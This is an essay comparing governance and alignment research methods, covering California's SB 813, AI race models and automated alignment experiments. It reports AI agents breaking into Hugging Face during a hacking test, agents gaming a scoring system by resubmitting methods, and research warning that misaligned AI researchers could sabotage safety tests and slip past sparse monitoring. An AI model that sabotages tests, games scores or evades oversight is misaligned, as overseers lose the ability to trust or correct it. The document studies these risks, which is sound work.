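Later researchers kept the requirement that companies buy regulation. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical model of markets for regulation, assumed a government strong enough to make every company that deploys advanced AI work with at least one regulator.

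By 2025 the idea had become voluntary. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the policy researcher Dean Ball, proposed rewarding developers who submitted to a private body with protection from tort liability, meaning lawsuits over harm, when users misused their systems.

Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, acted as what Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur. In *How Fathom’s Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations*, its chief strategy officer, Andrew Freedman, cited polls in which 65% of voters said they would trust a coalition of companies, scholars and policy experts to develop guardrails for AI, compared with 50% for the companies alone and 45% for the federal government. He described a regulatory market as a system in which governments require companies to buy regulation, but certification under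 Fathom's plan was voluntary. Fathom chose to reward certification through tort law partly because every state has it, so a standard set in one state could influence the others.

In 2025 Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the plan in California as SB 813. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyzes an early version, under which the attorney general would choose the private certifiers. If one of them had certified a model before it injured somebody, the model's developer could use the certificate as a defense, except against claims of intentional misconduct. The committee's analysts warned that immunity gives companies less reason to be careful and makes injured people bear the losses. They also noted that the attorney general could not change a certifier's plan, that each certifier would audit its own independence, and that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped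 to become a certifier itself.

The state's Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, and so did the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members might have lost cases because of it. The committee still passed it 10–0, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Fathom's model still included the promise of legal protection in October 2025, when Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Freedman expected similar bills in two other states.

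### How much of the idea survived

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how it will choose "independent verification organizations" and when it will remove them.

| | Clark and Hadfield | SB 813 in spring 2025 | SB 813 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do AI companies have to take part? | Yes | No | No |
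| Who decides what regulation must achieve? | The government | The private certifier, in a plan that the attorney general approves | Other state laws, if they apply. The agency only sets criteria for verifiers |
| What can the private body do? | Impose requirements and collect fines | Grant or withdraw certificates | Assess systems and report |
| What does a company get from it? | It meets a legal duty | A defense against many injury claims | Evidence that it can show a court |

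The state will still vet private experts and can still drop the bad ones, as Clark and Hadfield wanted. But the plan no longer requires companies to hire these experts, and the state no longer sets its own targets. The legal shield that replaced the hiring requirement is also gone. Instead, a clause makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Companies therefore have less reason to hire a verifier than under either earlier plan, and without customers there may not be much of a market. *Both eyes open* assumed that companies could not opt out, so its model no longer describes the policy.

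Clark and Hadfield studied credit rating agencies, the private firms that rate the safety of bonds, as an example of private oversight that failed before the 2008 financial crisis. SB 813 addresses one such danger by letting a company pay its verifier at market rates but barring payment that depends on the result. A verifier that hopes to be hired again the next year may still have a reason to favor the company.

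A companion law, AB 1405, is stricter about auditors. From 2029, only people on a state register may carry out audits that companies need in order to comply with California law. But AB 1405 does not require AI companies to hire an auditor.

The law could still be a first step. Clark and Hadfield thought regulatory markets might begin with a voluntary scheme, which an industry group would run until a public agency could take over. If California later requires audits, it will already have a way to decide who can do them. In their updated proposal, *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Hadfield and Clark, who is now at Anthropic, still wanted governments to make companies buy regulation.

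### The incidents of summer 2026

During a test of their hacking abilities in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and published its findings in August. SB 813 can look like a perfect case of Kingdon's theory, in which a shocking event occurs when a proposal is already prepared.

The dates of the votes make this less convincing. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that the Senate passed the bill 31–7 on 27 January and an Assembly committee passed it 11–2 on 1 July, both before the break-in. The full Assembly passed it 67–6 on 30 August, one day before the session's deadline for passing bills, and the Senate then accepted the Assembly's changes with no votes against. The bill was already doing well before the break-in, and the legislative calendar alone could explain when it passed.

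The incidents may have won over some of the bill's opponents or made a veto less likely. Newsom had vetoed a broader AI bill in 2024, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI declared its support for both laws on the day he signed them and that a software trade association opposed them. La Nación's *California cambia las reglas para auditar la inteligencia artificial* reports that the state government said recent incidents strengthened the case for controls. But politicians tend to mention the latest news whatever their reasons for acting, and none of this pressure produced a law that requires AI companies to undergo audits.

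The incidents may have had more effect, if any, after the signing. On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. He also raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside AI companies and of a government-verified "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

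Clark and Hadfield warned that after a crisis, politicians might push private regulators aside and dictate the details themselves. So far, Newsom has instead considered giving the verifiers a larger role, but this isn't a fair test of the warning because California had no approved verifiers for anyone to blame.

Early work clearly gave the people behind SB 813 more time. They had been negotiating for more than a year, whereas someone who started from nothing after reading about the break-in in mid-July would have had about six weeks to devise a scheme, find a senator and get a bill through both houses.

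### How early to prepare

Dafoe valued drawing up blueprints for the international control of AI, even though he expected early ones to fail. He quoted Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. A blueprint would depend on facts nobody has yet, such as how strong governments will be, what risks people will see, and at which points anyone could control AI research.

SB 813 fits this view fairly well. Clark and Hadfield's detailed example was about attackers who fool the image-recognition systems of commercial drones, and they barely mentioned the language models that now worry California's legislators. The bill kept their idea of private bodies under public supervision but dropped most of their design. Dafoe's pessimism about blueprints may still be right for the case he had in mind, a treaty between rival powers, which is harder to plan than a domestic licensing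 scheme.

*Which questions can't we punt?* argues for postponing more of the work on AI strategy, the study of how to handle the arrival of advanced AI.

1. There are more questions than today's researchers have time for.
2. At some point, AI will greatly increase the amount of research that people can do. A rough guess is a hundredfold increase in about five years, though it could take anywhere from 1.5 to 15.
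3. After that, most of what researchers could add today will matter much less, unless it has already helped someone or has made the increase come sooner or go better.
4. Researchers should therefore concentrate on decisions that people have to make before then, even if later decisions matter more in the end.

On this view, researchers should now study which early choices will be hard to reverse, and whether the checks on political power will still work once AI does much of society's work. They should not spend much time yet on laws for living alongside superintelligent agents, or on how to divide up galaxies. The piece still recommends a quick first attempt at some postponed questions, in case researchers have misjudged what can wait. It also recommends work on basic concepts, since AI may learn to do research with existing concepts before it can invent good new ones.

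The strength of the third step depends on how much of the work can be sped up. With a hundred times the capacity, researchers could do five years' work in about 18 days if all of it sped up equally. If a tenth of the work could not go any faster, because it involves long experiments or waiting for other people, the total would be about six and a half months. A government that had to decide within a month of the capability's arrival would then get most of the analysis too late.

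Much of the delay in governance comes from waiting for people to accept proposals. Kingdon thought specialists and politicians need time to get used to a new idea, a process he called "softening up." SB 813 spent about a year and a half in the legislature, where its supporters dropped the legal shield and a planned state commission. An AI system could have drafted many versions of the bill in an afternoon, but legislators would still have had to find one they could defend to their voters.

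The case for postponement also depends on fairly continuous progress, with small transformations coming before large ones, so that people get some warning and some help. If AI systems improve very suddenly, the postponed questions could become urgent before there is any extra capacity to answer them.

Dafoe and the advocates of postponement agree that nobody should spend years perfecting the details of a distant treaty, but they differ over what else planning is good for. Dafoe mainly wants it to produce experts whom people in power trust, and even very capable AI advisers may need time to earn that trust. This is a good reason to train people on problems that will arise soon, where they can also build a reputation, but a weaker reason to train them on how to divide galaxies.

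### Acting before the evidence is complete

A policy window may open before researchers know enough to use it well. The *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025 by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called this the "evidence dilemma." Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for better evidence and AI improves suddenly, they may have no time left to protect people.

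Acting too soon can do harm. *Reproducibility* describes a 2010 economics paper that reported a sharp fall in growth once a country's external debt reached 60% of its national income. The paper came out while governments were deciding how to respond to the 2008 financial crisis, and some used its findings to justify cutting public services. Other economists later found errors in its calculations and no common relationship between debt and growth across the countries. If the paper had come out in a quieter year, its mistakes might have done little harm before someone corrected them.

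Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell made the opposite case in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agreed that policy needs evidence, but argued that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks altogether. They pointed to the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, in which companies tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence. AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own systems, so a government that relies on them to volunteer it may wait a long time. The three researchers concluded that the first rules should help people find and study the risks, and listed 15 goals for such rules.

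This does not remove the dilemma, but it limits the harm done by an unnecessary rule. A government can repeal an incident-reporting requirement that turns out not to be needed, and companies will have lost some staff time. Without the requirement, records that the government later needs may not exist. SB 813 is only a modest step of this kind. It requires verifiers to send the state yearly summaries of their methods, but an AI company that never hires a verifier reveals nothing under the law.

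In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) proposed a reporting rule with a technical deadline in mind. They work at Apollo Research, which studies the risk that AI systems will deceive people. "Handoff" is their term for the process by which AI companies give their own research over to AI agents, until no person directs or approves it. According to the paper, companies expect to complete this process in 2027 or 2028. Pistillo and colleagues want the US government to set a minimum standard for reporting how far it has gone, because companies now choose when to publish this information and measure it in different ways.

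If a legislature took as long as California took over SB 813, it could easily pass its law after the handoff was complete. This is presumably one reason the proposal would assign the first version of the standard to a government task force.

### Alignment has deadlines too

Technical researchers may also need to hurry, but their deadlines are less obvious than those of governance researchers. A theorem about debate is still valid after a legislative session ends, and engineers can use a better training method on the next model.

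Governance research often depends on policy windows, but technical alignment research has deadlines too. A method for keeping an AI system honest is much less useful if it arrives after the system has deceived people and done serious damage. When MIRI's leaders stopped supporting agent foundations, they said it was unlikely to produce results soon enough. Alignment results can also go out of date. For example, a technique for supervising a model by reading its written reasoning would stop being useful if companies moved to models that reason without writing anything down.

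Short timelines therefore put pressure on alignment research too, though researchers might relieve some of it by leaving work to AI. *Which questions can't we punt?* suggests postponing, by default, much of the work on aligning superintelligent systems, while continuing work on misalignment in earlier systems and on making those systems safe enough to trust with harder tasks. Soares and Fallenstein made a similar distinction in 2014, when they preferred to work on problems that people could not safely hand over to AI later.

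The plan works best where checking is much easier than doing. If an AI system proves a theorem in a formal language, a simple program can verify every line, so it hardly matters whether the system is trustworthy. Researchers could hand over a lot of such work to AI systems.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from May 2026, takes the other side, and there are good reasons to do so. Much of alignment research depends on judgement, such as whether a test resembles real use closely enough. Even the advocates of postponement worry that AI systems might overwhelm researchers with convincing but worthless work. More studies would not necessarily help. Suppose each of 100 studies has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, about ten will be wrong and the others will tend to expose them. If one AI system wrote them all and their correctness depends on the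 same assumption, there is a 10% chance that all 100 are wrong and agree with one another.

The AI researcher might also be misaligned. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such a system could sabotage safety tests or influence the training of its successors, passing its faults from one generation to the next. They report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish models in commercial use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. People also see very little of what the agents do. From OpenAI's published figures, Pistillo and colleagues infer that the company's monitoring system sent at most 0.01% of its internal coding agents' work for further review. These estimates are rough because the companies chose which numbers to publish, but human review would look thorough only if the estimates were wrong by a very large factor.

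Some alignment work therefore has to come first. Before people leave alignment research to an AI system, they need a way to tell, without taking its word for it, whether it is doing the research honestly and well. They need this by the time they stop checking the system's work, which could be well before superintelligence arrives. A research plan that counts on five more years would miss that deadline if the companies keep to their schedule.

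Alignment researchers can't delay that date on their own. An AI company could delay it by keeping people in charge of important decisions for longer, but it would risk falling behind its rivals. A government could make all the companies under its authority wait, if somebody has a workable rule ready when a policy window opens.

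## Social-science methods and laboratory methods

Governance researchers draw on many disciplines to judge whether a rule would work before a legislature adopts it. Dafoe's 2018 agenda covers the political, economic, military and ethical sides of AI, with chapters on subjects such as inequality, surveillance, public opinion and international security. The research also requires people who can measure technical progress. Dafoe admitted that some topics were beyond his expertise, and he invited experts to write short reviews of neglected ones. Alignment agendas draw on a narrower range of disciplines, mostly machine learning and mathematics.

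Economists, historians and machine-learning researchers may disagree about what counts as good evidence, but the standard concepts of internal and external validity help to compare their work. A study has internal validity if its conclusion is right about the cases it examined, and external validity if the conclusion also holds elsewhere, such as in another country or for a later AI system. A well-run laboratory experiment usually has high internal validity. External validity is hard to establish in both governance and alignment research, because the AI systems that worry people most do not exist yet.

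### A formal model of a race

A formal model is a set of mathematical assumptions from which a researcher deduces consequences. Dafoe cited the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, when he wrote that the risk from misaligned AI is probably much greater if companies or countries are racing.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winning team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

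Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ determines how much skill matters. When μ is small, the teams are close in skill, so cutting corners can easily decide the race.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose there are n teams and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* × e, so the expected gain is about ε*s*e/μ. The expected loss is ε/n, the extra chance of disaster from cases where the team would have won anyway. The team stops lowering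 its safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(en), or chooses total safety if μ is at least en. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

Similar reasoning gives the chance of disaster when the teams know more. The figures in this table come from the model's formulas for two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
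|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Knowledge is dangerous here because it gives teams a reason to cut corners. A team that learns it is weak can only hope to win by taking risks. When everyone knows everything, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is only 0.1 ahead at e = 1 chooses a safety level of 0.1, which makes the chance of disaster 90%. Adding competitors can also increase the danger, and with five teams instead of two, the 0% in the second row becomes 60%.

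A model like this can show that certain assumptions lead to a conclusion few people would have guessed. Only a mistake in the algebra could refute that result, but real races may not resemble the model, and changing one assumption may change the conclusion. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. It models a race between two states in which luck also matters. A state that is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time if *m* is 1 and more than 99% of the time if *m* is 10.

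They found that public knowledge of everyone's capability is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is high. A government deciding whether to publish its position in a race would therefore need to know how much small leads matter, and neither model can provide that number.

Models can still help people decide what to measure. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyzes whether rivals could keep an agreement to slow down. No such agreement lasts if the danger from racing is low enough, while one can last if the danger is high enough, no matter how long violations take to discover. In between, an agreement can last only if violations are discovered quickly. Racing is also a possible outcome in every case, so quick discovery does not guarantee cooperation. This result gives negotiators a reason to find out how long a training run could stay hidden.

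### The history of the Baruch Plan

Researchers can also study how governments handled similar problems in the past. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, examined the failed attempt to put atomic energy under international control after the Second World War. They relied mostly on historians' accounts, with some original documents, and focused on 1944 to 1951. They compared seven proposals, including the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented in June 1946, and drew nine lessons.

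Zaidi and Dafoe warned against using the outcome of this single episode as the main evidence, because one large shock could have changed it. They looked instead at how people formed beliefs and made choices. One of their lessons is that officials muddle through more than they plan. General Groves of the Manhattan Project, who cared intensely about secrecy, supported publishing a semi-technical account of the bomb in August 1945. He wanted to justify the project's cost and to mark out what people could say in public about atomic energy. He also believed, wrongly, that the account would be of little use to the Soviets, whose secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

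Their most important claim is that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved international control. The Baruch Plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the Americans would have revealed nothing comparable at that stage. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that this asked the Soviets to show their only two cards before the game went on. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his country's survival, and he had been fully committed to building a bomb since August 1945.

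New documents could refute this claim, for example by showing that Stalin would have accepted inspectors in return for a real concession. Zaidi and Dafoe had less evidence for it because historians have written less about Soviet policy than about American policy. Part of that evidence is what the Soviet negotiator Andrei Gromyko remembered forty years later.

Historical lessons can also fail when the new case differs from the old one. Zaidi and Dafoe themselves listed many differences between nuclear technology and AI. States controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas companies build most AI. Nuclear tests are easier to detect than AI development. A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being an advantage. People had also seen what happened to Hiroshima, and they may get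 no such warning about a future technology.

Some lessons from nuclear history should carry over to AI better than others. The inspection problem came more from military secrecy than from the properties of uranium, so it could easily return when governments discuss monitoring AI chips. American officials were confident they would keep their lead for many years because they held mistaken beliefs about Soviet industry and ore, and a similar mistake about AI would have different causes. Zaidi and Dafoe considered proposals for the international control of aviation the next best comparison. Their conclusion would be stronger if the inspection problem was just as serious there.

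### Asking experts

A survey can establish what a group of people thought at a certain time. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues sent a survey to 92 leading experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. The 51 who replied rated how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. Of these respondents, 98% agreed at least somewhat with each of several practices, including assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities and letting outsiders audit models.

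The response rate was 55%, so 41 people's views are missing. If all of them had disagreed about audits, support would have been about 50 out of 92, or 54%. That is very unlikely, but no analysis of the 51 replies could rule it out. Somebody also had to judge who counted as a leading expert. Interviews with non-respondents, or a survey of a different group, could overturn the result.

Even complete agreement on the practices would not show that they work, and it would leave most of the details open. METR tested OpenAI's model in 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and California's new law lets companies decide whether to hire a verifier. Someone who agreed in 2023 that outsiders should audit models might accept both arrangements or neither.

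The survey is now mainly useful as history. It shows that experts inside and outside the companies already wanted audits three years before California passed a law about who should be trusted to do them. Repeating the survey with the same people would show whether they had changed their minds.

### Evidence reviews and legal analysis

Sometimes many studies already exist, and the task is to interpret them. In a review published by Anthropic, independent researcher David Roodman and Anthropic employee Maxim Massenkoff examine the evidence on worker retraining. Governments are likely to consider paying for retraining if AI takes people's jobs, so it matters whether earlier programs helped.

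Reviewers have to decide which studies to trust before they combine them. In a hypothetical example, people who finish a retraining course earn $6,000 a year more than when they enrolled. Most of them enrolled just after a layoff, when their earnings were unusually low. The earnings of similar people who never took the course rise by $5,000 a year over the same period, so the course itself may have added only $1,000. A review that averaged simple before-and-after studies with randomized trials would make retraining look better than it is.

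Reviewers usually weight each trial by one over the square of its standard error (a measure of how far chance could have moved the result), so more precise trials count for more. If one trial finds a gain of $2,000 with a standard error of $500, and another finds a gain of $500 with a standard error of $1,000, the first counts four times as much and the combined estimate is $1,700.

A large new trial could overturn that estimate, as could the discovery that researchers had left disappointing trials unpublished. But even a review that is right about the past can mislead readers about AI. A welder could once retrain as a bookkeeper because firms needed bookkeepers. If AI takes over bookkeeping before she finishes the course, the old trials will overstate how much it helps her. Readers should also check which studies the reviewers left out, especially when a reviewer works for a company whose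 products might cause the layoffs.

Researchers use legal analysis to work out what the law already requires and how a court might apply it to something new. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues) divides the research on liability for AI into three parts. Some researchers study how existing law applies, others use precedents to predict what regulators will do, and others design laws and tools that would help hold someone responsible. An audit log, for example, could help show whose decision caused an injury.

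Lawyers often reason from one kind of case to another. The Anthropic Institute suggests that naval law on abandoned ships might be relevant to AI agents that run without human oversight. A lawyer can show how far the comparison holds, but a judge could later reject it. Unlike a laboratory result, a court's ruling can make a legal claim false even if the judge reasoned badly, at least until a higher court or a legislature changes it.

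### An alignment experiment

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do a kind of alignment research on their own. They chose ten ways a model can misbehave.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that someone has disguised |
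| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes secret or harmful actions to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | States something that conflicts with what it otherwise treats as true |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
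| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the model on three to five tests. Before trying again, agents could read one another's methods and scores. They could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers threw out any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

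A method's score on each test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. A model that rose from 40% to 85% on a test gained 45 of a possible 60 points, for a score of 75%. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which falls further than an ordinary average when one score is low. Scores of 90%, 90% and 10% have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%.

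The agents improved the models on all ten failures. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The researchers also held back one test for each failure that the agents didn't know about, and the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten tests. If the methods had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, that would happen about once in 1,000 tries. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

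Chen and colleagues could repeat their whole process with one part changed and see what happened, whereas nobody can repeat the negotiations of 1946 without Bernard Baruch. When the agents could no longer read one another's findings, their score on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. The researchers ran each version only once, so they treated this result as suggestive. In another comparison, 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

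### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

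The researchers warned against treating this as a direct comparison. People submitted an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, which makes it look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues added that researchers at leading AI companies might have had better incentives and more time to develop strong ideas.

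The size of the difference also depends on which human result one uses. For deception, Anthropic compared the agents, which closed 85% of the gap, with human researchers, who closed 20%, but the 20% was the average of six people's ideas. Anthropic also reported that its best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal somewhere between 60% and just over 70%.

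A fairer trial would let people see their scores and revise their methods for as long as the agents did, then test the best methods from each group on new questions. It would be expensive, since Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour and spent about $4 an hour on each agent, but nothing about the subject prevents it. Even if people won, the agents' speed may matter in practice. Chen and colleagues suggested that people could choose the tests, let agents search for promising methods and then improve the best ones.

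### What a measured outcome leaves open

A test score makes an experiment easy to repeat, but the score may not measure what people care about. When the agents improved a model on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. Using several tests reduced this problem, but all of them measured known failures. Nobody has a benchmark for a failure that has not appeared yet or that occurs once in a million conversations.

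Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. They measured the effect on general abilities mostly with tests of mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, so a method might have damaged other abilities. They caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, most often by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by luck, and a more deceptive agent might have been harder to catch.

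One part of the study came closer to the situation that worries alignment researchers, in which people use one AI system to align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. This data closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general capabilities, so the result provides little evidence about supervising a system far more capable than its supervisor.

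Other alignment questions have no agreed score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which Irving helped write, warns that even if no AI agent sabotages the work, research by agents could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. People would then be confident that a system was aligned when it was not. The risk is greatest for tasks that people find hard to judge. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that were easy to measure with existing benchmarks, which is partly why their evidence is strong.

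### Does it matter that history happens only once?

A critic of governance research could say that its findings are weaker because nobody can rerun history. A machine-learning researcher who suspects that a result was luck can train the model again, but a historian who thinks Stalin's suspicion doomed international control can't repeat 1946 with a more trusting leader. Zaidi and Dafoe also thought that any of several obstacles might have been enough to doom it, and their effects are hard to separate with only one case.

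Some governance questions can be studied in a laboratory, though wars, treaties and other rare events are hard to study that way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simple race. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last.

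The researchers set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, they predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose the unsafe option about as often at 60% as at 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns among the 338 people in their main analysis. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they had fallen behind. These findings are less certain than the finding that the predictions failed, because the researchers looked for them after seeing the first results. The researchers set how much risk each player faced, but they did not control who fell behind. Players had often fallen behind because of their own earlier choices, so they may have differed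 from the leaders in other ways. A new trial could give randomly chosen players a head start to test whether falling behind causes unsafe choices.

Anyone can run a laboratory trial in which strangers play a short game, but the players don't have advisers, voters and an army to think about, as a prime minister does. Historians have an advantage here because they can study what Stalin and Truman did in a real arms race.

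Curtis and colleagues suggested another kind of governance experiment, on how groups of citizens could best reach agreement about AI. Researchers would first decide what a good discussion should achieve and then test different ways of running one. These tests could show fairly reliably which format helps people agree. The results would matter less if companies held the discussions only for show, so Curtis and colleagues wanted the participants to have real power over decisions.

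Researchers can also look for natural experiments, in which events outside their control affect some people and not others. In a fictional example, one state requires hospitals to audit their AI tools and a neighboring state does not. Over two years, harmful errors fall from 10 to 6 per 10,000 patients in the first state and from 10 to 9 in its neighbor. If the two states would otherwise have followed the same trend, audits prevented about 3 errors per 10,000 patients. The estimate would be wrong if, say, the first state had also hired more nurses.

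Comparing states with and without an AI law works better for studying hospitals, schools and employers than for studying the companies that build the most advanced models. There are only a few such companies, and they sell the same models in many places. If one state's law makes a company improve its model everywhere, patients in a neighboring state without the law benefit too, and the comparison makes the law look less effective than it was.

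Alignment researchers also have to generalize from the cases they can study. They can train a small model a thousand times, but they can't test a superintelligent system because nobody has built one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) treats what to do once models are smarter than people as an open question for alignment research. Repeating experiments on today's models would make the results for those models more certain, but it wouldn't show whether they hold for superintelligent ones.

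Alignment experiments usually give better evidence than governance research about what caused a result. Alignment researchers can also check their predictions each time a more capable model appears, whereas someone who studies treaties may wait decades for another good case. But checking against the next model only helps if its failures are visible and people can still correct them. Governance researchers face the same limit with a first AI catastrophe, which could be too serious to learn from.

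### Alignment research on people

Some alignment questions are about people, which blurs the contrast between the two fields' methods. In 2019, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that methods such as debate depend on how well human judges reason. They suggested studying this before AI systems could argue well, by having people play both the debaters and the judge.

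An experiment on whether debate helps people judge answers uses the methods of psychology. Suppose 200 people answer questions about a long document they have not read. Half hear a debate between two people who have read it, and the rest hear from a single adviser, who may be lying. If 80% of the debate group and 70% of the adviser group answer correctly, debate seems to help. But with only 100 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anything from −2 to 22 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 10 points, the researchers would need about 290 people in each group. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their experts, 580 one-hour sessions would cost $87,000.

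Recruiting enough people does not guarantee external validity. Students may judge debates differently from engineers, and both may do worse when they are tired or when the subject is political. A result with human debaters may not hold for AI systems that are much better at persuading people, and a result with current AI systems could be out of date a year later. In experiments of this sort, Barnes found that debaters could hide an error in a mass of hard subclaims. The finding changed the theory of debate because theorists could turn it into a mathematical problem, but many findings about human error will be harder to express mathematically.

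Chen and colleagues' experiment also included a small study of people, which was its least certain part. They had to decide who counted as an experienced researcher, how much to pay the participants and how much time to give them, and different choices might have changed the result. Schuett and colleagues faced much the same problem when they chose their 92 experts.

Language models may be a poor substitute for human subjects, even if using them saves money. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the race game of Fernández Domingos and Han with language models as the players, and reports that the models' strategies were more extreme and less varied than people's. The same could be true of models that stand in for human judges. A debate that convinces a hundred copies of one model might still fail to convince many people, because the copies are likely to share the same blind spots.

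## Forecasts as evidence and as a subject of research

Researchers in both fields prepare for AI systems that nobody has built yet, so they have to guess which systems will come and when. Forecasts can play three roles in their research agendas. Researchers may assume a forecast when they decide which problems matter, study how to predict AI progress better, and promise to produce forecasts for decision-makers.

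### Assumption, subject and output

Governance agendas use forecasts in all three ways. Dafoe began his 2018 agenda with an assumption taken from a survey of AI experts. The typical respondent saw about a 10% chance that AI would transform welfare, wealth or power within a decade, and about a 25% chance within two. He warned that these numbers were not especially reliable, because nobody knew whether the respondents were calibrated (whether, for example, things they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time). But he only needed to show that the subject deserved attention, and a rough estimate of 10% was enough for that.

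He then made forecasting a subject of research, asking how to measure the inputs to AI progress, such as computing power, talent and data, and how to model its outputs. He complained that experts made occasional predictions, nobody measured how right or wrong they were, and the experts then perhaps changed their minds. He wanted researchers to derive many predictions from rival theories so that people could compare and check them. If the models failed, researchers would at least have "hard evidence of our ignorance."

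More recently, the Anthropic Institute has said it wants to give early warning of economic disruption. Anthropic also asks which measurements from inside AI companies could provide warning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* argued that governments should require AI companies to track and publish such measurements.

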